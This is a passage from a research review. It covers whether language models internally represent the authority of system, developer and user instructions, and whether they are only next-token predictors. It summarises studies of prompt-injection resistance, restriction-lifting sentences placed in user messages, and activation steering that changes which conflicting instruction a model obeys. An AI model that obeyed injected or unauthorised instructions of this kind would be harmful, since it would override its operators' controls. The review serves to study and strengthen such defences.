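If a model answers in French against the company's command, the reply alone doesn't show why. The model's activations may contain nothing that distinguishes the company's command from the user's, or they may identify the company's command correctly but later layers give this information too little weight to change the answer.

The behavioural studies offer some hints about whether models register a conflict and which source has priority. In Geng's basic set-up, Llama 3.1 70B mentioned the conflict in 20.3 percent of its replies, but in those it still met the user's constraint more often than the system's (37.7 against 30.7 percent), so noticing a conflict is not enough to resolve it correctly. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it met only the system's constraint 47.9 percent of the time, only the user's 0.7 percent, and otherwise neither.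 But a model can notice that two instructions are incompatible without registering which source has priority. Not mentioning a conflict is no better as evidence, since a model may register it and say nothing. In Laddha's study, at most 2.9 percent of the decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

Models can also follow a ranking when the prompt states it. Laddha and colleagues labelled instructions with priority numbers and added a rule that lower numbers win. When the largest Qwen 3.5 model wrote out its reasoning, it followed this rule in 95.4 percent of decided conflicts. The same model followed an operator's instruction in the first message over a conflicting one only 36.8 percent of the time. So it can apply a stated ranking, but either it doesn't infer the ranking from the roles or it doesn't act on what it infers.

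The effects of warnings are ambiguous in the same way. In the revised version of the benchmark, a detailed warning about instructions in tool outputs raised Grok's resistance from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, but Nova's only from 31.6 to 35.2 percent. Grok may already have distinguished tool text from the user's message and only started to act on the difference when warned. The warning may instead have made it more likely to resist anything that looks like a planted command. Nova may not encode the source of the text, or it may encode the source but not act on the warning.

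A positive result is more informative because it shows that information about the role reaches the output. The developer role, for example, makes gpt-oss more likely to follow the same words in the same place. The model may represent the developer as having authority, or it may only have learned to favour text that follows a certain marker. To find out which, researchers have to examine the activations, for instance with probes that predict which instruction the model will follow. Asking the model who wrote "Reply only in English" wouldn't show this, because it could find the answer in the conversation even if it hadn't used that information when it replied in French.

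## How authority is represented inside the model

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions, the lower-ranked one, or neither. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt. The 120,000 prompts extend Geng and colleagues' benchmark, which sets system messages against user messages and uses three social cues (the CEO, the *Nature* paper and the majority).

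The probes' AUROC, pooled over the three outcomes, rose steeply in the early layers and levelled off around layer 10. It exceeded 0.89 for every kind of conflict. It rose earlier and higher for conflicts between system and user instructions than for those involving social cues. Zeng concludes that the model encodes its decision early, and more strongly when the conflict is between roles.

However, a probe can get a high pooled AUROC just by assigning a high probability to the most common outcome. Suppose the user wins 85 percent of conflicts, the system 5 percent and neither 10 percent (invented shares, though Llama does mostly follow the user). A probe that ignored the activations and gave these three probabilities for every prompt would score 0.90. The activations do add information, since the score rises across layers, but the higher score for system-user conflicts may come largely from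 one outcome being so common in them.

Zeng also compared the directions the probes learned. The directions for the three social cues resembled one another but had a cosine similarity of about zero with the direction for "the system wins". This would make sense if the model represented roles and social status separately, but it could also reflect the layout that the three social prompts share, with both constraints in one message. Low similarity is weak evidence that two probes have found different things. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues later applied three probing methods to the *same* outcome in the same model, the resulting directions had average similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30.

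Next, Zeng measured how much each constraint contributes, through the attention heads, to the logit of the reply's first token. The two constraints moved that logit in opposite directions in 25.6 percent of system–user prompts and 16.4 percent of majority–minority prompts. (The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17 percent for system–user prompts.) Among these opposed cases, the system's constraint had the larger effect in only 10.9 percent of system–user prompts, while the majority's did in 71.7 percent of majority–minority prompts. Opposite effects can occur even if nothing in the model registers that the instructions are incompatible, though Zeng counts them as detecting the conflict. For example, if the first token is "Je", the word "French" should raise its logit and "English" should lower it.

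Finally, Zeng tried to make the model follow system messages over user messages, as it follows majorities. The steering vector was the mean activation on majority prompts minus the mean on system–user prompts, at layer 12. In one example, one message required the model to name the capital of China in fewer than 5 words, and the other required at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the reply regardless of which message required the short answer. In another example, the messages conflicted over how often to use the word "like". The steered model used it 20 times when the system message required at least 10 uses, and 339 times, in a loop of nonsense, when the system message required fewer than 2.

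Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role. But the vector could equally be making the text in these examples shorter or more repetitive. A random vector of the same size also shortened the reply in one of the two word-count tests. Either way, the vector didn't give the system message priority.

### The System Authority Delta

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as bulleted or numbered lists, English or Spanish, and formal or casual tone. They combined each pair with 50 tasks, swapped which constraint came from the system and which from the user, and worded each side's instructions five ways. A program checked the replies. When given only one constraint, every model complied at least 94 percent of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged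 from 10 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 96 percent for the highest-scoring model.

To separate the effect of the system role from a preference for the first or last instruction, the researchers also put both instructions in a single user message and defined the System Authority Delta:

delta = share that follow the system message − share that follow the same instruction when it comes first in one user message

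Suppose a model follows the first instruction in 40 percent of the single-message conflicts, but in only 11 percent when that instruction is in the system message. The delta is 0.11 − 0.40 = −0.29. This is the actual delta for Llama-3.1-8B, but the two shares are invented. A delta of 0 would mean that moving the instruction to the system message made no difference. The delta uses only the plainest wording of the instructions, whereas Llama's overall share of 0.10 averages over all wordings.

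| Model | System Authority Delta | Conflict replies that comment on the contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9 |

Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure because its chat format has no system role and inserts the system text into the user's turn. The delta should therefore be near zero, and it is. A third of its replies comment on the contradiction, a far higher share than for the models that favour the system message.

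For the other models, the delta also includes the effect of the message boundary, which made models less likely to follow the first instruction in Laddha and colleagues' tests. The negative deltas may reflect this effect rather than any response to the system role. The positive deltas are harder to explain this way, because the boundary should make models less likely to follow the system message. gpt-oss-20b also followed the system message 27 points more often when it was worded as having absolute priority, but the same wording made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B.

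### Predicting and changing the winner in Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B rarely follows the system message, which makes it a good model for finding a signal that fails to reach the output. Balp-Straffon and colleagues took activations at the last token of the prompt, half of them from conflicts in which the model went on to follow the system message. Difference of means predicted which message the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression with 0.92, and the covariance-corrected probe with 0.97. The surface-feature baseline scored 0.80.

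That baseline is probably too low. Its classifier added up separate scores for each pair of constraints, each wording and each direction of the conflict. But the effect of direction depends on the pair. If Llama tends to produce plain text rather than JSON, and numbered lists rather than bullets, it will follow the system instruction when that instruction specifies plain text or numbers, but not when it specifies JSON or bullets. The classifier can't learn this pattern because it scores the pair and the direction separately. A better baseline might close part of the 17-point gap.

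Probes also predicted the winner in Qwen2.5-7B (0.95) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93), but these scores come from less informative positions. The Qwen score comes from the last token of the reply, when the reply already shows who won, and the gpt-oss score comes from the first token of the reply.

Probes did well even at the end of the system message, where the activation can't contain anything about the user's instruction, which comes later. A probe there can use only the content and wording of the system message's instruction and the model's usual preferences. These probes' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers tested them at other positions.

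A signal for the system's authority should also hold across different kinds of constraint. In Qwen, probes trained on one category, such as formatting, averaged 0.68 on that category but only 0.50, which is chance, on the others. In gpt-oss, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56. Much of the high overall accuracy therefore seems to come from recognising particular constraints.

The steering experiment used only Llama-3.1-8B and four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and an opening "Hello" or "Greetings". Without steering, 13.2% of coherent replies followed the system message. The researchers fitted a logistic regression direction to each conflict at layer 12 and added the average of the four directions at every step of the reply. At the best strength, this raised compliance to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, the averaged direction reached 39.5%,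 compared with 11% to 26% for the four separate directions. The covariance-corrected direction separated the outcomes best at this layer, but steering with it reached only 15.6% and produced refusals and repetition.

The average of the four directions may work better because it keeps what they share and cancels what is specific to one conflict. In conflicts over lists and opening words, it made the model follow the system message more than 65 percent of the time, whichever of the two options the message called for. A vector that only promoted bullets would make the model disobey the system message whenever it called for numbers. This result is the best evidence in the study that the model represents which side to follow separately from what that side requests.

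In the other two conflicts, steering worked in only one direction. Steered replies followed the system instruction 85 percent of the time when it was for plain text but almost never when it was for JSON, and 95 percent of the time when it was for the present tense but almost never when it was for the past. The vector may simply have favoured ordinary prose. The program that checked tense also mostly looked for past-tense verbs, so it counted at least one steered reply in the future tense as present.

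### Authority or the planned reply

A signal that predicts which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow may represent the model's upcoming output rather than anyone's authority. Suppose the user asks for French and another instruction asks for English. By the end of the prompt, the model may already be preparing to write in French, and a state that means "French comes next" would also predict that the model will follow the user.

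In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added a wrong hint to medical exam questions and attributed it to people ranging in rank from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. The higher the rank, the more often models gave the wrong answer. When the hint was attributed to a physician, Llama-3.1-8B got only 15 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without a hint right.

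For each question where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the last-token activation without the hint from the one with it. Adding this difference to the run without the hint reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model. The average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7 percent, no more than a random vector did. They conclude that the authority signal is entangled with the content of each question. But each vector might instead carry the hinted answer, such as "B", which would also explain the result, because different hinted answers would cancel out in the average.

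To separate authority from the planned reply, an experimenter has to swap the content of the instructions. One could take a candidate state from prompts where the system message specifies English, the user requests French, and the model replies in English, then copy it into a prompt with the two languages swapped. The reply will be in English if the state encodes a plan to write English, and in French if it encodes the priority of the system message. In the second case, the same state should also make the model more likely to follow the system message in conflicts about lists or length, including conflicts that weren't used to find the state.

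The test would also have to put the system's instruction last in half of the prompts. In the experiments by Zeng and by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, it always comes first, so a state that favours the earlier instruction would look the same as one that favours the system. Steering passes the first part of this test on conflicts over lists and opening words, but those conflicts helped to define the vector, and nobody has tested the reversed order.

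Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, ran a similar test for factual claims. Their prompts gave a wrong answer to a trivia question and attributed it either to a verified expert source or to the user. Models accepted the answer more often when it was attributed to the expert source. They used the activations over the attribution to compute a direction that separates source from user, after removing what the two kinds of endorsement had in common. They then added or subtracted this direction without changing the prompt.

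| Model | Source's lead over user (points) | Change when shifted from source to user | Change when shifted from user to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

In each model, the intervention removed more than half of the source's advantage, although the claim and possible answers stayed the same. It also worked when the attribution came before the question, and the same change at random tokens had almost no effect. A plan to give one particular answer can't explain these results. Kumar and Chopra caution that the direction may include more than the speaker's identity, since "verified expert" and "user" differ in several ways. Accepting a claim also differs from obeying a command, so the result doesn't show that models represent the system message's right to overrule the user.

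Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, changed the strength of the information that attention heads copy from each instruction. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more, they multiplied the system's information by 3.5 and the user's by 0.25. In one set-up, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system message rose from 6.8 to 83.5 percent. But the researchers had to specify which text had priority. When they applied the method in reverse to prompts about a CEO and an intern, Llama followed the CEO 14.9 percent of the time instead of 42.1 percent. Because the method can make the model favor either instruction, even a large increase in compliance isn't evidence that the model itself ranks them.

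### What models learn in place of role

Training a model to favour the system message may teach it something other than how to distinguish roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built like that of Wallace and colleagues, then tested it on requests that the system message told it to refuse. They added a sentence lifting the restriction either to the user's message, which has no authority to lift it, or to the system message, which does. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 percent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2 percent when it was in the system message. The original model refused 100 and 74 percent of the time, so training had made the model less sensitive to the role.

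To see what models learn instead, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which it had to treat the system message as the task and the user's message as data. The system message might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer. If the user then writes "What if humans could live forever?", the model should reply "Hypothetical" and not discuss immortality.

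The trained model did much better on tests of a different kind, but it had learned the shortcut of treating certain types of task as instructions wherever they appeared. Its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data weakened this shortcut.

The new model had a second shortcut. It treated whatever came first as the instruction. In one test, it had always carried out the system's task, but its success rate fell below 50 percent when the researchers put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the task. Putting similar sentences after the task lowered it much less.

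To rule out an effect of the sentences' meaning, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead. In another version, they added no text and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. In both cases, the further the task was from the start, the less reliably the model treated it as an instruction.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the few tokens marking each role give too weak a signal. They propose leaving a gap in the position numbers, so that if the system message ends at position 8, the user's message might start at 521 instead of 9. On one set of tests, this raised Llama's score from 33 to 62 percent and Gemma 2 9B's from 70 to 92 percent, but on another, Llama's score fell from 90 to 85 percent. The gap makes the boundary clearer by changing position numbers, so it doesn't make the model depend less on position. The experiments used small training sets, and developers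 who train on far more varied conflicts may get better results.

Style can have a similar effect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that the role that probes read from a model's activations depends more on how a text sounds than on its label.

### Marking the role of every token

Because the influence of a few markers may fade over a long text, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for the role to every token. This is the ISE method that Zverev and colleagues compared with their rotation:

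input = token embedding + role embedding

The method has four role embeddings, one each for the system, the user, data and the model's own output. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, this adds only 16,384 weights. The model learns the embeddings during fine-tuning, along with its other weights. Average resistance to instructions that should have no authority was up to 15.75 percentage points higher on one benchmark, and up to 18.68 points higher on another, than in models fine-tuned on the same data without role embeddings.

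*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the idea by adding a second learned vector for each role, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it by using five levels of priority in place of the usual roles. Zverev and colleagues also tried rotating the data embeddings in Qwen3 8B by different angles. Their separation score peaked at 71.4 percent at 90 degrees and fell as the angle increased or decreased from there.

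A role embedding makes the source of each token readable from the first layer, but it doesn't rank the sources. The four vectors start out as arbitrary labels, and the network has to learn from examples that "system" outranks "user". Wang and colleagues' swap test would show whether it has learned this. If a model with role embeddings still carried out the same task after the contents of the system and user messages were swapped, the labels would not be determining which task it carries out.

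A model can have information about an instruction's source and still not use it when writing a reply. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave Gemma-4-31B a system message that required English, followed by ordinary conversation and then a request for French. As the conversation in between grew from one exchange to eight, compliance with the system message fell from 61.7 percent to zero. But when asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model almost always detected the conflict, even in the longer conversations.

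## Whether "next-token probability engine" is the better description

Gemma-4-31B can report that a request for French breaks a higher-priority instruction and still reply in French. One could explain this by calling the model a probability engine, since French usually follows a request for French. Whether that explains anything depends on what "probability engine" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different claims.

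The *output claim* is that a model turns a text into a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, as the mathematical paper *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The bar means "given". Any probability distribution over texts can be written in this form, including that of the sentences a particular novelist might write. The output claim is therefore true of every language model by construction, and we can't learn from it what happens inside one. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes Shanahan, who holds the output claim, calling next-token prediction "an engineering fact".

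The *co-occurrence claim* is that a model holds only statistics about which words go together. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument in this direction. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which combines pieces of its training text "without any reference to meaning". Bender, Gebru and colleagues reason that a language pairs forms with meanings, whereas the training data contains only forms, and that this data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They conclude that a model's text can't rest on an intention or on a model of the world. But they treat what models learn about linguistic *structure* as an interesting question, so the strict co-occurrence claim goes further than they do.

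The *forecasting claim* is that the probability of the text is the best guide to what a model will get right. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defends a moderate version of this claim.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a system that predicts words could in principle use their meanings, and that a parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything. Only the co-occurrence claim rules out internal representations of negation, instructions and authority.

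### A probe for likelihood

If models track only which words go together, then a probe that seems to detect truth must be detecting likely text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with likelihood probes, which they trained only to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts.

The likelihood probes accurately classified plain statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false, because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in that set. In the negated versions, the correlation is −0.89. For example, "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true, but few people would write it. The probes did worse than chance on sets like this, where likely statements tend to be false.

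A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50 percent. A lower score means the probes did detect likelihood, but relying on it produced wrong answers. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did much better on such sets, so they must have detected something other than likelihood in the activations.

The steering results are less clear. Marks and Tegmark added or subtracted each direction while Llama 2 classified plain statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. In the table, 100 percent would mean that the model classified a false statement as true with the same confidence as it did an actual true statement, or the reverse.

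| Model and direction | False treated as true (%) | True treated as false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, truth | 85 | 97 |
| Llama 2 13B, likelihood | 70 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B, truth | 81 | 95 |
| Llama 2 70B, likelihood | 68 | 27 |

The truth direction worked better in every case, especially at making true statements look false. But the likelihood direction had a large effect too, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why. Repeating the experiment on negated statements would help, because there a direction for likelihood and a direction for truth should push the model's judgement in opposite ways.

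Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed, so the model may be tracking what people generally assert. That interpretation is reasonable, but it gives up the strict co-occurrence claim. "Nariz" and "nose" occur together both in the statement that "nariz" means "nose" and in its negation, but people generally assert only the first.

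### Grammar and the probability of a sentence

Linguists have long distinguished whether a sentence is grammatical from whether anyone is likely to write it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table" in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. This sentence contains a common grammatical mistake, but it is almost certainly more likely to be written than a correct sentence about a key so rusted that it no longer fits the keyhole.

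In one study, researchers damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from news and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words in each. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On three English test sets, the probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own sentence probabilities did. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but one described something implausible, the probabilities did better than the probe. The two measures correlated only weakly to moderately, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and test set.

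In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether their probes relied on sentence probability. They fitted some probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their data and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to label improbable sentences as grammatical and then fail on new sentences. Across 25 models, average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points compared with probes fitted on ordinary samples, and in some models it rose.

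The small drop means less in the smallest models, where the probes often did little better than chance and had little accuracy to lose. Li and Kim fitted probes on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, and detected grammaticality in 13.4 percent of 67 test sets for the smallest model and 94.0 percent for Qwen3-14B. Their probes also picked up a little of other properties that make sentences acceptable, such as plausibility or factual truth. Probes for one kind of grammatical error worked on other kinds 55.9 percent of the time and on these other properties 11.2 percent of the time.

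Wang and colleagues showed that a sentence's probability can also be predicted moderately well from the activation at its last token. So these models encode both grammaticality and probability, which are not the same property. Neither study intervened on the activations to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, so this is weaker evidence than Marks and Tegmark's.

A separate signal for grammar is also compatible with the output claim. The activation at a full stop has to help predict what comes after the sentence. Careless or scrambled text is probably followed by more of the same, so registering that a sentence was broken would help prediction even if its words were individually common.

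### Planning a rhyme

Some of the best causal evidence about what models represent besides the next word comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers split Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation into features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works across layers. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line.

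The researchers then suppressed those features and injected others, and the line ended differently. This worked only at the line break, so the features there were more than a by-product of the rhyme. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports similar results with simpler methods that are easier to apply to many models. Steering could change the rhyme a model wrote or the answer it gave to a question.

Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted the finding with the view that AI models are autocomplete machines that only predict the next word. The finding refutes the idea that nothing in the model concerns words after the next one, but it is consistent with the claim that the model outputs next-token probabilities. Planning helps a next-token predictor because knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" makes the words leading up to it easier to predict. Attention heads at later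 positions can also read what the model stores at the line break, so training adjusts that stored information to improve predictions at those positions.

Planning also makes it more plausible that the signals predicting whether a model will follow the system or the user are plans for the reply rather than records of authority. If models choose a rhyme word several tokens ahead, they could easily choose the reply's language in advance.

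### Good predictions without the underlying structure

The strongest experimental support for scepticism about internal structure comes from networks trained on sequences other than language. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1).

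They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The m's are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like Newton's law to predict orbits, it should have adapted easily. Instead, the forces it predicted fitted a different nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems. In three of those formulas, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

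That comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the orbits gave the network little information about the planet's mass, which it needed to calculate the force. But the network could work out distance from the positions, so this can't explain the formulas that ignore distance.

The experiment with the board game Othello is closer to language, because the pieces on the board are a hidden state behind a sequence of moves. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict moves, and the networks' top-ranked moves were legal about 90 percent of the time or more. The researchers then gave each possible board a random label, trained the networks on a few labelled games, and checked how they labelled new games. Two games that reach the same board should get the same label. The transformer trained on Othello scored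 0.703 on this, no better than the 0.708 of one without that training. It was also worse at giving different labels to different boards, scoring 0.624 compared with 0.843 without the training.

The Othello networks mostly confused boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to output the whole board, they often produced wrong boards that still allowed the right moves. Yet linear probes had read the board from another Othello network almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to read many different states from the same activations, and that a probe can't show which of them the network uses.

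Their test is also limited because it measures what a network relies on when it learns a *new* task. A network might use its representation of the board to choose moves but not to learn arbitrary labels.

The Othello result suggests that training on prediction preserves distinctions that affect the next token and can lose others. "Not" often affects the next token, so there is no reason to expect models to ignore it, but they may represent it only in as much detail as prediction requires. Gemma's tendency to give a stock alternative to "Madrid" fits this. "Paris" is an acceptable answer for every country except France, so the model can predict well without an internal state that means "any city except Madrid".

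### When prior probability forecasts failure

McCoy and colleagues predicted how language models would behave from what their training rewards. They expected a model trained to predict Internet text to do better on common tasks than on rare ones. They also expected it to do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter because only one answer is right. They expected the probability of the input to matter less than the probability of the answer.

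They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In one, the model decodes a message in which each letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers used sentences from a news site, versions with unlikely words substituted, and versions with the words shuffled. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable case (%) | Accuracy, less probable case (%) |
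|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | version of the task | 42 | 23 |
| Encode into a cipher | input | 21 | 11 |

They explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule, where "∝" means "is proportional to":

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

A perfect decoder would set P(input | answer) to zero for every wrong answer, so P(answer) would make no difference. An imperfect decoder leaves several answers possible, and P(answer) then favours the more common ones. When the right answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", GPT-4 replied "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour "Annathon" by 9 to 1 but "Annabeth" is 20 times as common. The probability of the right name is then 9/29, or about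 31 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the amphibian prompt if one takes logarithms:

log odds of "mammal" over "frog" = log odds without "not" + effect of "not"

A moderate effect will overturn a weak preference for "frog" but not a strong one. This agrees with results on other prompts, where models repeated an excluded answer more often when they had been confident in it, and Qwen used a forbidden word more often when that word was more probable to begin with. One could have predicted both results without knowing anything about Qwen's attention heads.

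The forecasting claim is empty if "probability" means the model's own probability for its reply to the full prompt, because the claim then only restates what the model does. McCoy and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing likely and unlikely sentences before they test the model. Rana's measure for Qwen also avoids it, because it comes from the prompt without the ban.

Prior probability is less useful for predicting how a message's role affects a model's behavior. Both gpt-oss models followed an operator's instruction much more often in a developer message than in a user message, even with the same words in the same position. The markers for those messages come from a chat format that OpenAI designed, so predicting the difference requires knowing what the later training rewarded, which the frequency of phrases in ordinary text can't show.

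McCoy and colleagues argue that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that models can't handle them. They also don't expect a model's training goal to explain all of its properties.

### When training stops imitating text

In pre-training, a model's probabilities estimate how often text occurs in human writing. If French follows a certain kind of request 70 percent of the time, a perfect predictor gives French a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, so the model still produces probabilities, but they no longer estimate how often anything occurs in human text. If only English replies are rewarded, the probability of English can rise towards 1 however often people would have written French.

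Grzankowski and colleagues take this as a reason to stop calling such models *just* next-token predictors. They compare the models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer started adapting it for children. WD-40, on this view, remains a water displacer even though people also use it as a lubricant, because the company developed it to displace water and has barely changed it since. Chatbots are more like Play-Doh because developers adapt them for answering questions.

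This argument is about a model's purpose. It weakens one premise of the stochastic-parrot argument, because when people rate a model's replies, training includes information about how readers responded, not only about which words occur together. It doesn't establish that the model has any particular internal state, since training for a new purpose might only strengthen associations that were already there.

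The old probabilities can still matter after reinforcement learning. A common method rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the right answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.25. A right answer with an old probability of 0.1 rises to 0.86, but one that started at 0.01 reaches only 0.36, even though the reward is the same.

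In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its written reasoning. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the *second* letter of each word with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for the first letter. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, and it used more on some rare tasks than on their common versions even when its accuracy was just as high.

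The researchers suggest that probability might affect how the reasoning is written or which line of reasoning is chosen. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to show whether either happens, or whether a penalty like the one above played a part. o1 is also only one early model, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models in general. McCoy and colleagues conclude that every kind of training a model has had must be considered, which makes their version of the forecasting claim broader than "it predicts text".

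### Levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Descriptions at all three levels can be true of the same system. A calculator, for example, adds numbers, does so by a procedure on binary digits, and runs that procedure on transistors.

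McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at the computational level. They write that a model may behave as if it weighed the prior probability of each answer without calculating that probability. The dispute over whether Llama suppresses "frog" or constructs a state for "not an amphibian" is at the algorithmic level. Both mechanisms could produce the same probabilities, so a model's sensitivity to prior probability isn't evidence against either.

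Grzankowski and colleagues argue that stopping at next-token prediction is arbitrary, since one could go further and say that the model only multiplies numbers. They also imagine one model trained to discuss baseball and another to give baking advice. Both models predict tokens, so that description can't explain why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. This is a fair objection to relying on the output claim alone. But a defender of the co-occurrence claim could easily reply that the baseball model saw little text about eggs. Showing that a model needs internal structure requires cases where word associations predict the wrong result, as they do in Marks and Tegmark's negated statements.

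The descriptions therefore conflict only on the strict co-occurrence claim that models have no internal states, and the experiments on truth and rhyme are evidence against that claim. The choice between the forecasting claim and an account of internal states depends on what one wants to know. Checking how strongly "amphibian" suggests "frog" is a quicker way to guess which prompts will make a model say "frog", but one has to examine the model's internal states to know that switching off late attention would make Llama-3.1 say "mammal" more often.

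Researchers could also measure how much the negation signal inside a model improves predictions of what it writes. They could take many negated questions on which the model had been equally confident in the excluded answer, record the strength of the signal in each, and check whether it predicts which answers the model repeats. If so, the signal contains information about the model's behaviour that prior probability does not. Otherwise, prior probability would be the better predictor for those questions, even though removing the signal still changes what the model writes.
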